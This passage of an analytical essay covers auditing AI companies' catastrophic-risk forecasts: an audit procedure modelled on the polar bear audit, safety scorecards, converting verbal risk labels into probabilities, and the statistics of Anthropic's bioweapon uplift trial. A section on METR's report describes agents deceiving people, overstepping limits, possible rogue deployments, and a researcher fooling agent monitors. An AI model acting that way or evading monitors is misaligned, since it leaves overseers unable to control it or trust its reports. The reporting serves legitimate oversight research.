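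On bias, the auditors rated all nine reports as influenced by politics, citing a heading on the title pages that described the work as supporting the "Polar Bear Listing Decision". The government scientists answered that the USGS was strictly independent of the decision and that the reports made no recommendation about it. James Cochran, a business school professor whose commentary appeared in the same issue as the audit, also looked for a recommendation in the two reports and found none. He thought the heading was probably a required format.

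The rebuttal attributed the remaining criticisms to errors or to misunderstandings of the Arctic, polar bear biology and statistics. *Polar Bear-Climate Connection Supported by New Study* (2009), a press release from Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, which employed one of the rebuttal's authors, noted that the audit team consisted of a physicist and two economists, with no biologist or climate scientist. The government scientists also criticised the principles themselves as too ambiguous and subjective for auditing scientific work. They wrote that anyone can claim to have a set of principles and criticise others for violating them.

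Amstrup also attacked the auditors' motives. In a note published in the New York Times piece *Polar Bear Listing Defended* (2009), he wrote that they had contracted with Alaska to justify its opposition to the listing. But the seven people who wrote the rebuttal were not neutral either, since each had helped write at least one of the nine reports. Their claim to have refuted everything is also hard to accept. Cochran agreed with them about recommendations and bias but wrote that both reports "unquestionably" violated several principles. In another commentary, Paul Goodwin, a forecasting researcher at the University of Bath, pointed out that estimating a causal relationship from five observations is inadvisable in any field. The auditors were wrong about the climate models and had almost no evidence of political bias, but they had a reasonable case about the single expert and the five years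 of data.

### Poor procedure and wrong forecasts

Nobody can yet score the government's forecasts, because the earliest is for 2045. The auditors' own forecast is even harder to score, because no version of it has a probability or a date. In their paper, they expected the population to rise modestly in the near future and recommended assuming no trend in the long term. Armstrong said in the press release that the rise would last a few years and then level off, while in their reply to the commentaries, the auditors expected slow growth to continue.

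Alaska joined hunting groups and others in challenging the listing, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the challenge in *In re Polar Bear Endangered Species Act Listing* (2013). PEER's *State of Alaska Wastes Millions in Frivolous Eco-Suits*, a press release from an advocacy group for public employees, put the cost to the state at about $1.5 million. The ruling did not settle whether the forecast behind the listing was right. The judges had to decide whether the government had acted reasonably on the evidence it had, and a reasonable decision can still rest on a forecast that turns out wrong.

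The audit does not show that breaking the principles made these forecasts less accurate. Cochran asked how the two reports compared with the forecasts behind other listing decisions, and whether similar faults had led to worse forecasts there. The auditors had not checked, and replied that common practice does not excuse ignoring scientific procedure. That is fair, but without a comparison readers cannot tell whether 15 per cent is unusually bad.

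Goodwin objected mainly to the step from a poor forecast to a decision. Even if the best single forecast is no change in bear numbers, there is still some chance of a collapse, and people might want to protect the bears even if that chance is 1 in 1,000. Few would accept the same chance of a meltdown at a nearby nuclear power plant over 20 years.

Likewise, an AI company's forecast that a model will not cause a catastrophe may come true even if the forecast is rated poorly in an audit, and a poor rating for an outside group's alarming forecast does not make the model safe.

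### The procedure

The following steps keep the better parts of the polar bear audit and try to repair the rest.

1. **Fix the document.** The auditor saves a copy and records its version and date. Companies revise these documents often, and the changes can matter. For example, xAI's draft safety framework contained specific capability thresholds that the final version left out.
2. **Extract the claims.** One person copies out every forecast word for word, with its page and the evidence offered for it, and leaves out measurements and decisions. Another person checks the list for omissions. If there are too many forecasts to rate, the auditors choose by a rule that they write down first, such as "every forecast that the release decision depends on".
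3. **Choose the questions.** The auditors decide which of the twelve questions apply to each forecast before anyone starts rating, so that nobody can drop a question because the answer is inconvenient.
4. **Rate separately.** At least two people score each forecast on each question: 2 if the forecasters followed the practice, 1 if they partly did and 0 if they did not. They write down the passage that each score relies on. The team needs someone who understands forecasting and someone who understands the danger in question, such as a virologist for biological weapons.
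5. **Measure agreement.** The auditors calculate how far the raters agreed before they discuss anything, and publish the figure. Armstrong and his colleagues wrote only that their first ratings were "substantially in agreement".
6. **Mark what is missing.** If the document does not contain the answer, the raters enter "not enough information" (NI). They do not enter 0, which would treat silence as a known fault, or leave the question out of the results.
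7. **Let the company reply.** The auditors send their draft to the company with a deadline, correct factual errors, and publish the reply next to the ratings. The company cannot veto publication. If it does not reply, the auditors record that without treating it as an admission.

Here is part of a completed sheet for an invented forecast, "It is very unlikely that a novice will build a biological weapon with this model's help before our next assessment":

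| Audit question | Rater A | Rater B | Agreed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Split into parts? | 2 | 1 | 1 | The company lists four steps to harm but estimates only one |
| 3. Separate forecasts combined by a rule? | NI | NI | NI | Nothing on how staff reached the judgement |
| 6. Reference class and base rate? | 0 | 0 | 0 | The company discusses its evidence in full and cites no past cases |
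| 8. Probability and period? | 1 | 1 | 1 | There is a period, but "very unlikely" is not a number |

A simple percentage of matching scores can exaggerate agreement, because two raters who say "no" most of the time will often match by chance. Suppose each rater answers yes or no to 60 items. Rater A says no 45 times, rater B says no 48 times, and they give the same answer on 51 items, or 85 per cent. Two people who answered at random in those proportions would still match on 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 65 per cent of items. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

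κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the 0, 1 and 2 scale, auditors can use a weighted version that counts a two-point gap as worse than a one-point gap. A low kappa on one question usually means that the question is vague, and the auditors should reword it and rate again. Measuring agreement partly answers the complaint that forecasting principles are too subjective, because it shows which ones two people can apply consistently. Kappa does not reveal a bias that both raters share, so a good pair would include one person who expects the company to do well and one who does not.

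It is best to report the results question by question. If someone insists on a total, the auditors can give a range, counting every NI first as a failure and then as a success. For the Amstrup report, that range would have been 15 to 37 per cent.

### What existing scorecards test

Several organisations already grade AI companies' safety documents, and an auditor can reuse some of their work. The most detailed scorecard for safety frameworks comes from the research organisation SaferAI. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion gets a score from 0 per cent (the framework does not mention it) to 100 per cent (the highest possible standard). The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing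 and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

The second column of figures below covers analysis and evaluation, the group closest to forecasting. This group includes questions such as how much risk a company will accept and which measurements would show that it has reached that level.

| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
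| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

Anthropic leads overall because of its scores for treatment and governance, but OpenAI and Meta do better on risk analysis. Even a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 39 per cent for risk analysis, compared with 75 per cent for governance. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and none published probability or severity scores for the risks it had identified. The scores are somewhat out of date because Stelling and colleagues rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

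SaferAI's process was more open than the polar bear audit but did not fully separate the raters. One researcher scored three of the groups and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until disagreements were minimal. SaferAI published its reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, and disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. A different organisation should have rated G42, although SaferAI's involvement does not show that the score is wrong.

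Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked only whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or whether the company keeps it. A company could score well for having thresholds even if it set them far too high. The choice of criteria also changes the ranking. Meta and Google DeepMind are one point apart in the table, but another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent because it also counted things like safety research.

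The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, gives companies letter grades on a broader set of subjects. Its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) ranked Anthropic first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, partly because Anthropic had run the only trials of biological risk with human participants. Those trials are a good reason to trust the company's measurements, but they do not show how well it predicts harm. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

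A third kind of scorecard covers how companies report their tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests.

These scorecards can help with the audit questions on outside checks, disclosure and stated probabilities. None of them has a section for base rates or for whether a company's earlier predictions came true, so the auditor has to rate those practices from scratch.

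### Who can see enough to audit

Anyone can audit a public document, but some of the answers will nearly always be NI. The polar bear auditors could not tell from the Amstrup report whether the team had judged uncertainty in an ordinary group meeting. Similarly, a system card may give a probability or a base rate, but it will rarely show whether forecasters made separate estimates before they talked or whether anyone scored last year's predictions. To find that out, an auditor needs to see internal documents and talk to the staff who made the forecast.

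Outside testers have mostly had a narrower job. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for stricter outside assessment, found that they focus on what models can do and how they tend to behave, and give much less attention to how a company manages risk. It also found that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them. One entry in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes testers who may publish only after the company has reviewed, and possibly redacted, their work.

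METR has had some of the deepest access so far. In 2026 it published its first Frontier Risk Report, on the risk that AI agents used inside AI companies could escape the companies' control. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it use their most capable internal models and gave it private information, including how they used the models and some undisclosed incidents.

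METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to finish, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which they took egregious steps to gain long-term power.

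The access produced evidence that public documents could not have supplied. A METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic and, acting as a misbehaving model, tried to get past the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning. METR therefore judged that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

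*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes METR's work in March as the first assessment to give outside evaluators employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents. That access would be enough to answer all twelve audit questions. METR was assessing the danger itself, though, and an auditor could also apply the questions to METR's report. For example, METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months", which gives a direction and a rough period but no probability. METR could check this forecast in a second exercise, which its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists for August to October 2026.

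METR relies on donors and does not have Alaska's kind of stake in the answer. But it needs the companies to keep giving it access, and it helped shape the practices it assesses. Other possible auditors also have conflicts. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, but they are direct competitors. People also move between AI companies and the outside groups that study them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should verify companies' claims, disclosed that one of its writers had since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. An audit report should list payments, past work for the company and job moves like these, including moves soon after publication.

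Most of this access is voluntary. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in who sits on the company's board, can request an outside review. This is useful if the company's managers would prefer not to have one, but the trustees have to decide to ask.

Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. These rules would prevent some conflicts of interest, but a company could still pick an auditor whose opinions it already liked. Alaska hired Armstrong and Green in the same year that they were criticising climate forecasts.

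The Illinois auditor will assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. This does not test the quality of the developer's forecasts, so a company that never promised to state probabilities or record its predictions could probably pass without doing either. California and New York require less, since large developers there only have to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. The state of Illinois may not see the full audit results. DLA Piper (2026) found no provision giving any state body an explicit right to unredacted audit reports, although developers must keep them for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

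### Whether companies act on what auditors find

The best evidence on this comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports by governments, universities and evaluation organisations, dated from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings. They classed 211 findings as evidence of a possible safety hazard in a particular company's model, and 179 of those met their criteria for significant risk.

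For 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. To count, a response had to be a definite step, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company had to link it explicitly to the finding. Companies probably fixed some problems without announcing the fix or crediting anyone, so the true rate of action is likely higher than 14 per cent. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

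A company may find it easier to ignore a forecasting audit than a finding that a safeguard has failed, because the audit identifies poor methods rather than an immediate danger. The rating sheet therefore needs another column for what the company agreed to change and by when, so that the next auditor can start by checking whether it made those changes on time.

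## Turning risk labels into forecasts that can be checked

For audit question 8, the auditor checks whether the forecasters stated a probability and the period it covers. AI companies usually describe the chance of a catastrophe with an adjective instead. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for an adjective, but an auditor can rewrite it as a forecast with an event, a period, a condition and a probability or range.

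### Anthropic's ratings during 2026

Anthropic says its risk reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the first two give their overall ratings in words. The first is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, and the second came out on 14 August. The August column below relies on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the second report.

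| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Raised, but no higher than low |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

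A misaligned model acts in ways its developers would reject, for example by sabotaging their safety research. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In April 2026 Anthropic again rated the risk "very low" for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but said it was higher than before. In August it raised the rating to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). These ratings show that Anthropic became more worried, but not whether the probability had doubled or risen fiftyfold.

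The August change may not reflect a new estimate. Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but chose "low" as a precaution. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), leaned towards "medium" and noted that the labels seem to have no strict definition. If Anthropic's "low" runs up to 2 per cent and Mowshowitz's "medium" starts at 1 per cent, they could be giving the same estimate different labels.

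Anthropic's use of the words also varies within a single document. In February's, the risk from automated research is "very low" in the table, "low for the time being" in the discussion, and "low" in the summary, which gives all four risks that rating. The security blogger wrote that the rating "stays at" low in August, which fits February's summary but not its table. Anthropic also later changed February's rating for known weapons to "low" after finding a long gap in one of its safeguards. Correcting an old rating is good practice, but without numbers readers can't tell how large the error was.

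OpenAI's wording is even harder to compare over time. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels" unless further measures "sufficiently minimize" it. Anthropic's labels can at least be ranked, but two models can both meet OpenAI's standard when one is ten times as dangerous as the other. According to its framework, OpenAI estimates the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the framework contains no estimates.

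Google DeepMind's phrase "expected harm at severe scale" comes closest to a forecast, but the company gives no figure for either the probability or the magnitude. A 1 per cent chance of 10,000 deaths and a 50 per cent chance of 200 deaths both come to 100 expected deaths, though most people would want to prepare for them differently.

### How readers interpret probability words

In 1951, the CIA's Office of National Estimates wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a historian who later ran the office, what that meant. Kent said the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. He told the story in *Words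 of Estimative Probability* (1964).

Later experiments found similar confusion about small probabilities. *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines* (Knapp, Raynor and Berry, 2004) reports a study of 120 heart patients. European guidelines reserve the word "rare" for risks of 0.1 per cent or less, but patients who read that pancreatitis was a "rare" side effect of a drug put their own chance of getting it at 18 per cent on average. Patients who saw the actual figure, 0.04 per cent, still overestimated the risk, but put it at about 2 per cent.

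In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested how people in 24 countries interpreted sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Readers took the panel's probability phrases to mean values closer to 50 per cent than its scientists intended. Adding the numerical range to the sentence brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

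How people read a probability phrase also depends on the event it describes. Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating environmental risks*, found that people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the outcome was more severe. Earlier work by Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox found that people also give a phrase a higher number when the event is common. A catastrophe is both severe and uncommon, so the first effect would raise readers' estimates and the second would lower them, and a company can't easily predict how readers will interpret "very low". The word "risk" adds to the ambiguity, because some readers will think only of likelihood and others will include the size of the harm.

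### Scales that fix what the words mean

Kent proposed giving each phrase a number with a margin. His colleagues did not adopt the scheme, but US intelligence agencies now have a similar one in Intelligence Community Directive 203, and the IPCC has its own. The table shows the lower part of each scale.

| Scale | Phrases for unlikely events |
|---|---|
| Kent (1964) | Almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5; probably not: 30%, give or take about 10 |
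| US intelligence | Almost no chance: 1–5%; very unlikely: 5–20%; unlikely: 20–45% |
| IPCC | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1%; very unlikely: 0–10%; unlikely: 0–33% |

A 15 per cent chance is "very unlikely" on the scale US intelligence analysts use but not on the one climate scientists use, so a company that borrows a scale has to name it. It should also print the numbers next to the words. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues gave 924 people sentences that used the intelligence phrases. Readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 32 per cent of the time without a guide and 66 per cent of the time when the range appeared in brackets after the phrase. Giving readers a link to the full table instead made little difference, and an appendix of definitions at the back of a risk report would probably do no better.

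Both official systems also separate how likely an event is from how good the evidence is. The intelligence directive forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. Anthropic's "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" breaks that rule, and readers could take it to mean either a low probability based on thin evidence or a probability that might turn out not to be low. Anthropic could avoid this confusion by giving the probability range in one sentence and explaining in another that confidence is low because the company had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help from a model would matter most.

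None of these scales suits catastrophes well, because nearly every rating would fall into the lowest band. The intelligence scale goes no lower than 1 per cent, and the IPCC's lowest phrase covers both 1 in 100 and 1 in a million.

### Marginal and absolute risk

A forecast also has to specify whose risk it describes. Anthropic's February report defines marginal risk as the risk its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. It defines absolute risk as the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

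Marginal and absolute risk can differ widely. Suppose ten companies have similar models, and each independently adds a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe in a year. The marginal risk from one company is about 0.2 per cent, and the absolute risk is 1 − 0.998^10, or about 2 per cent. The gap widens if the models are substitutes. If an attacker needs only one capable model and can choose among ten, the absolute risk might be 5 per cent. Each model's marginal risk would still be close to zero, because the attacker could use one of the other nine, so all ten companies could truthfully report a negligible marginal risk.

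In February, Anthropic applied the same label to both quantities in all four categories. The label can fit both if the bands are wide or both risks are tiny, but readers may assume that the two probabilities are similar.

The difference matters under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic promises to assess absolute risk for each threat and to acknowledge significant risk even if its own contribution is small. If it finds the industry-wide risk "high" and goes ahead partly because others pose the same danger, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These checks are sensible, but they depend on the word "high", which the policy does not quantify.

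Companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic compares a model's help with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Neither comparison measures marginal risk as Anthropic defines it, because that depends on what rival models can do today.

### Converting one rating

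Anthropic's February report rates the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". This rating is a good example because the report contains most of what a forecast needs. The probabilities below are invented. An auditor should ask the company for its own figures and never present invented ones as the company's.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning and sets no threshold in deaths or dollars. A checkable event might be: "Someone deliberately releases a known pathogen, and the outbreak does at least as much damage to the United States as COVID-19 did." Anthropic cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the country about $16 trillion (range: $10 trillion to $22 trillion). The resolution criteria would also have to name the body that decides whether the release was deliberate. Smaller attacks would need a separate forecast, perhaps with OpenAI's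 figure of more than 50 deaths as the threshold.

A forecast period of one year fits the threat better than the gap between risk reports. Anthropic expects a novice to need help from a model for weeks or months, so an attack whose preparation begins under one report could happen after the next is published.

The rating depends on the assumption that Anthropic's safeguards work, above all the classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous exchanges. Suppose the chance of the event is 0.1 per cent if the safeguards work all year and 2 per cent if they fail for a long time. If the chance of a long failure is 10 per cent, the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.29 per cent, nearly three times the figure if the safeguards work all year. A company can publish either number, but it has to say which one it is.

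With the comparison added, the forecast might read: "Over the next year, Claude's availability adds 0.1 to 1 percentage points to the chance of this event, allowing for possible failures of our safeguards."

Suppose two board members read only the original label. One takes "very low but not negligible" to mean an extra risk of 0.1 per cent, and the other takes it to mean 5 per cent. They have to decide whether to withhold the model for a year. Doing so would remove all of the extra risk but cost society $50 billion in lost benefits.

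| | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Extra probability in a year | 0.1% | 5% |
| Expected damage avoided by withholding | $16 billion | $800 billion |
| Cost of withholding | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Choice | Release | Withhold |

The break-even probability is $50 billion divided by $16 trillion, or about 0.31 per cent. The low and high estimates of the damage put it at 0.5 and 0.23 per cent, roughly a factor of two apart, while the two readings of the label differ by a factor of 50. In this example, a clearer probability would therefore help the board far more than a better estimate of the damage. The board could not decide from a range of 0.1 to 1 per cent alone, because the range contains the break-even point, but it would learn that the decision is close and that more evidence is worth paying for.

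The comparison also matters here. If the second reader's 5 per cent were the absolute risk, and attackers could easily switch to another company's model, withholding this one would avoid much less than $800 billion of expected damage.

A year without an attack would hardly show which reader was right, because it has a 99.9 per cent chance under the first reading and a 95 per cent chance under the second. Even ten such years in a row are only about 1.65 times as likely under the first. Shorter-term predictions are easier to score, and Anthropic has published at least one. In 2025 it predicted that highly effective, publicly known ways round its classifiers would be available on "1 day out of 5–10, or less", which allows 18 to 36 days in every 180. In February it reported that it knew of no such days in more than six months. The prediction has no end date, but someone could still score it.

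### The case against numbers

The most common objection to numerical risk estimates is that they imply false precision. In February, Anthropic explained why it is hard to predict real attacks from test results. It does not know how skilled the attackers are, experts disagree about how much hands-on experience matters, and the tests use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. A figure such as 0.31 per cent could make guesswork look like measurement. But "very low" rests on the same guesswork and hides how wide the uncertainty is. A range of 0.01 to 3 per cent would represent that uncertainty more honestly than either the single figure or the label.

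Experiments partly support this objection. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) found that national security professionals who received numerical estimates were less willing to back risky actions and more willing to gather further information, the opposite of what critics of numbers had feared. But when the professionals made estimates themselves, using numbers increased their overconfidence, especially among the weaker forecasters. This is a reason to train estimators and to combine several of their estimates.

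Precision can also carry information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, rounded nearly 900,000 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project into broad categories like those on the intelligence scale. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. The questions resolved fairly soon, so the result may not hold for estimates of the chance of a pandemic.

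Legal exposure is harder to answer. If a company publishes a 1 per cent chance of mass death and the deaths occur, lawyers will quote the figure in court. The company might reasonably prefer to describe the risk with an adjective, or be tempted to publish a lower number. But omitting the number would not remove the problem, because a court may be able to obtain internal estimates, and "not negligible" would also look bad to a jury. As a compromise, the company could give the figures to an auditor or regulator under seal and publish them when the forecast period ends. The public would have to wait, but the company could not change the forecast after submitting it.

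Staff may also disagree. On automated research, Anthropic wrote in a February report that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". The company can still publish a forecast without consensus by collecting separate estimates and reporting the median and the spread. It already asks its staff similar questions. For the same report, it asked 16 of them whether there was a better than even chance that Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools, and none thought there was.

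Ordered bands would meet most of these objections. A company could use five bands for the chance of an outcome within a year: below 0.01 per cent, 0.01 to 0.1, 0.1 to 1, 1 to 10, and above 10. Staff estimates ranging from 0.2 to 0.8 per cent would all fall in one band. If the estimates ranged from 0.05 to 5 per cent, the company would publish three bands, and readers would see how much the staff disagreed. A change from one band to the next would also have a known meaning, unlike a change from "very low" to "low". Bands do not remove the legal risk, and a company could still choose one that is too low.

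### Risk thresholds stated as probabilities

A probability is most useful when the company has also decided how much risk is too much. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies state this limit directly. In their template, the likelihood of a particular kind of attacker using a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

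Other industries already express acceptable risk in numbers. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. UK nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

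Koessler and colleagues also recognise verbal thresholds, such as proceeding only if someone judges the risk to be low, but they found these very uncommon in regulation. Anthropic uses its labels in roughly this way. In February, it concluded that its continued development passed a cost-benefit test for society, citing its belief that all four risks were low.

Their main argument for numerical thresholds is that these limit harm to society directly, while a capability is only a proxy for that harm. A shared unit such as expected deaths also lets a company treat biological and cyber risks consistently. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder to accept whatever level of risk is later estimated.

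The greatest weakness is that estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company first decides how much risk it will accept, then maps the routes from a model's abilities to harm, and finally works out which level of ability would push the risk over the limit. For example, suppose 20 groups a year would each have a 0.01 per cent chance of success without the model, or about 0.2 per cent altogether. If the company will accept an increase of at most 0.1 percentage points in that total, it needs stronger safeguards for any model that would raise each group's chance by more than half. Test results would still drive most release decisions, but the company could explain why it set the capability threshold where it did.

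Someone also has to weigh the harm against the benefits and decide how much to spend on reducing it. These are value judgements, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the best claim to make them. They also warn that thresholds give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. A company that sets its own limit at 0.1 per cent and makes its own estimate can produce a figure just below that limit, so someone outside the company needs to check both the limit and the estimate.

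## Checking whether capability tests predict harm

A company that bases release decisions on test results needs tests that show which side of a threshold a model is on. Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts the real outcome it stands for. A driving theory test has predictive validity if people with high scores later have fewer crashes, and insurers can check this because crashes are common. Biological attacks are too rare for anyone to check a company's biology tests this way.

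An auditor can still ask how the company chose the cut-off, how much the score would change if someone repeated the test, and how often the test would miss a dangerous model. The auditor can also ask whether the score agrees with any outcome closer to actual harm, such as what people manage to do in a laboratory.

### Anthropic's weapons-planning trial

Anthropic wanted to measure more than a model's quiz performance, so it compared people who had the model with people who had only the internet. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, it ran a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

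The control group averaged 25 per cent and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, each give or take 13 points. Anthropic put the uplift, or how much better people do with a model than without it, at 2.53 times. According to Anthropic's threat analysis, an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and one of 5 or more would add significant risk. Anthropic did not show how it arrived at these thresholds when it described the trial. The thresholds refer to real-world uplift, and Anthropic applied similar ones to written plans as a precaution, which is cautious only if a model helps people more on paper than in practice.

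Another problem is that this trial could not have reached the upper cut-off, an uplift of 5, because the control group scored 25 per cent and a perfect score is only four times that. Anthropic's alternative cut-off, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means a gap of 80 points, since the other group would have had to score 105 per cent. A score of 70 per cent would have reached the lower cut-off.

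Opus 4 was therefore seven points below the line. It would also have reached the line if the control group had scored slightly lower, at 22.5, since 63 divided by 22.5 is 2.8. With so few people in each group, differences of this size can easily come from who happened to take part.

How uncertain the uplift is depends on what "± 13" means, which Anthropic did not define. It could be the spread between individual people, a 95 per cent margin on each average, or a standard error, which is the typical error in an average. For a ratio of two averages, the standard error of its logarithm is approximately:

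√[(standard error₁ / average₁)² + (standard error₂ / average₂)²]

If 13 points is the standard error, this comes to √[(13/63)² + (13/25)²] = 0.56. Dividing and multiplying 2.53 by e^(1.96 × 0.56), which is about 3, gives a 95 per cent range of about 0.8 to 7.6. The table repeats the calculation for the other two possible meanings of the 13 points, with nine people per group. The last column is calculated without assuming any view about the uplift before the trial.

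| Meaning of "± 13" | 95% range for the uplift | Chance that the true uplift is above 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread between individuals | 1.8 to 3.6 | 29% |
| 95% margin on each average | 1.4 to 4.4 | 36% |
| Standard error of each average | 0.8 to 7.6 | 43% |

All three ranges include 2.8, so the trial's below-threshold average is only weak evidence that the model is really below the threshold. Anthropic similarly found the result so close that it was "unable to rule out" the need for its stronger ASL-3 safeguards, and it released Opus 4 with them.

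The error range matters more for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, because Anthropic released it with lighter safeguards. The group using it scored 42 ± 11 per cent, an uplift of 1.70. The same three calculations put the chance that its true uplift was above 2.8 at about 0.5, 5 and 20 per cent. Anthropic could remove this fortyfold difference by stating what ± means. Anthropic also had evidence from Deloitte staff with experience in biosecurity, who questioned both models over three days and noted substantially increased risk only from Opus 4.

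A trial of this size also often misses dangerous models. If a model's true uplift were 3, the trial would give a figure below the 2.8 cut-off in roughly 36 to 45 per cent of repeats. A company can reduce these misses by clearing a model only when the top of its uplift range is below the cut-off. With the middle meaning of "±", Sonnet 4's range reaches 3.0, so it would have needed a larger trial or the stronger safeguards.

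### An old result for a new model

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed the 2.53 figure in the column for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic explains in a note that the figure is for Opus 4, because it had not run the trial on Opus 4.6. It now saves these expensive trials for weaker models whose need for ASL-3 safeguards is in doubt. Opus 4.6 already had those safeguards, so another trial would not have changed the decision to apply them.

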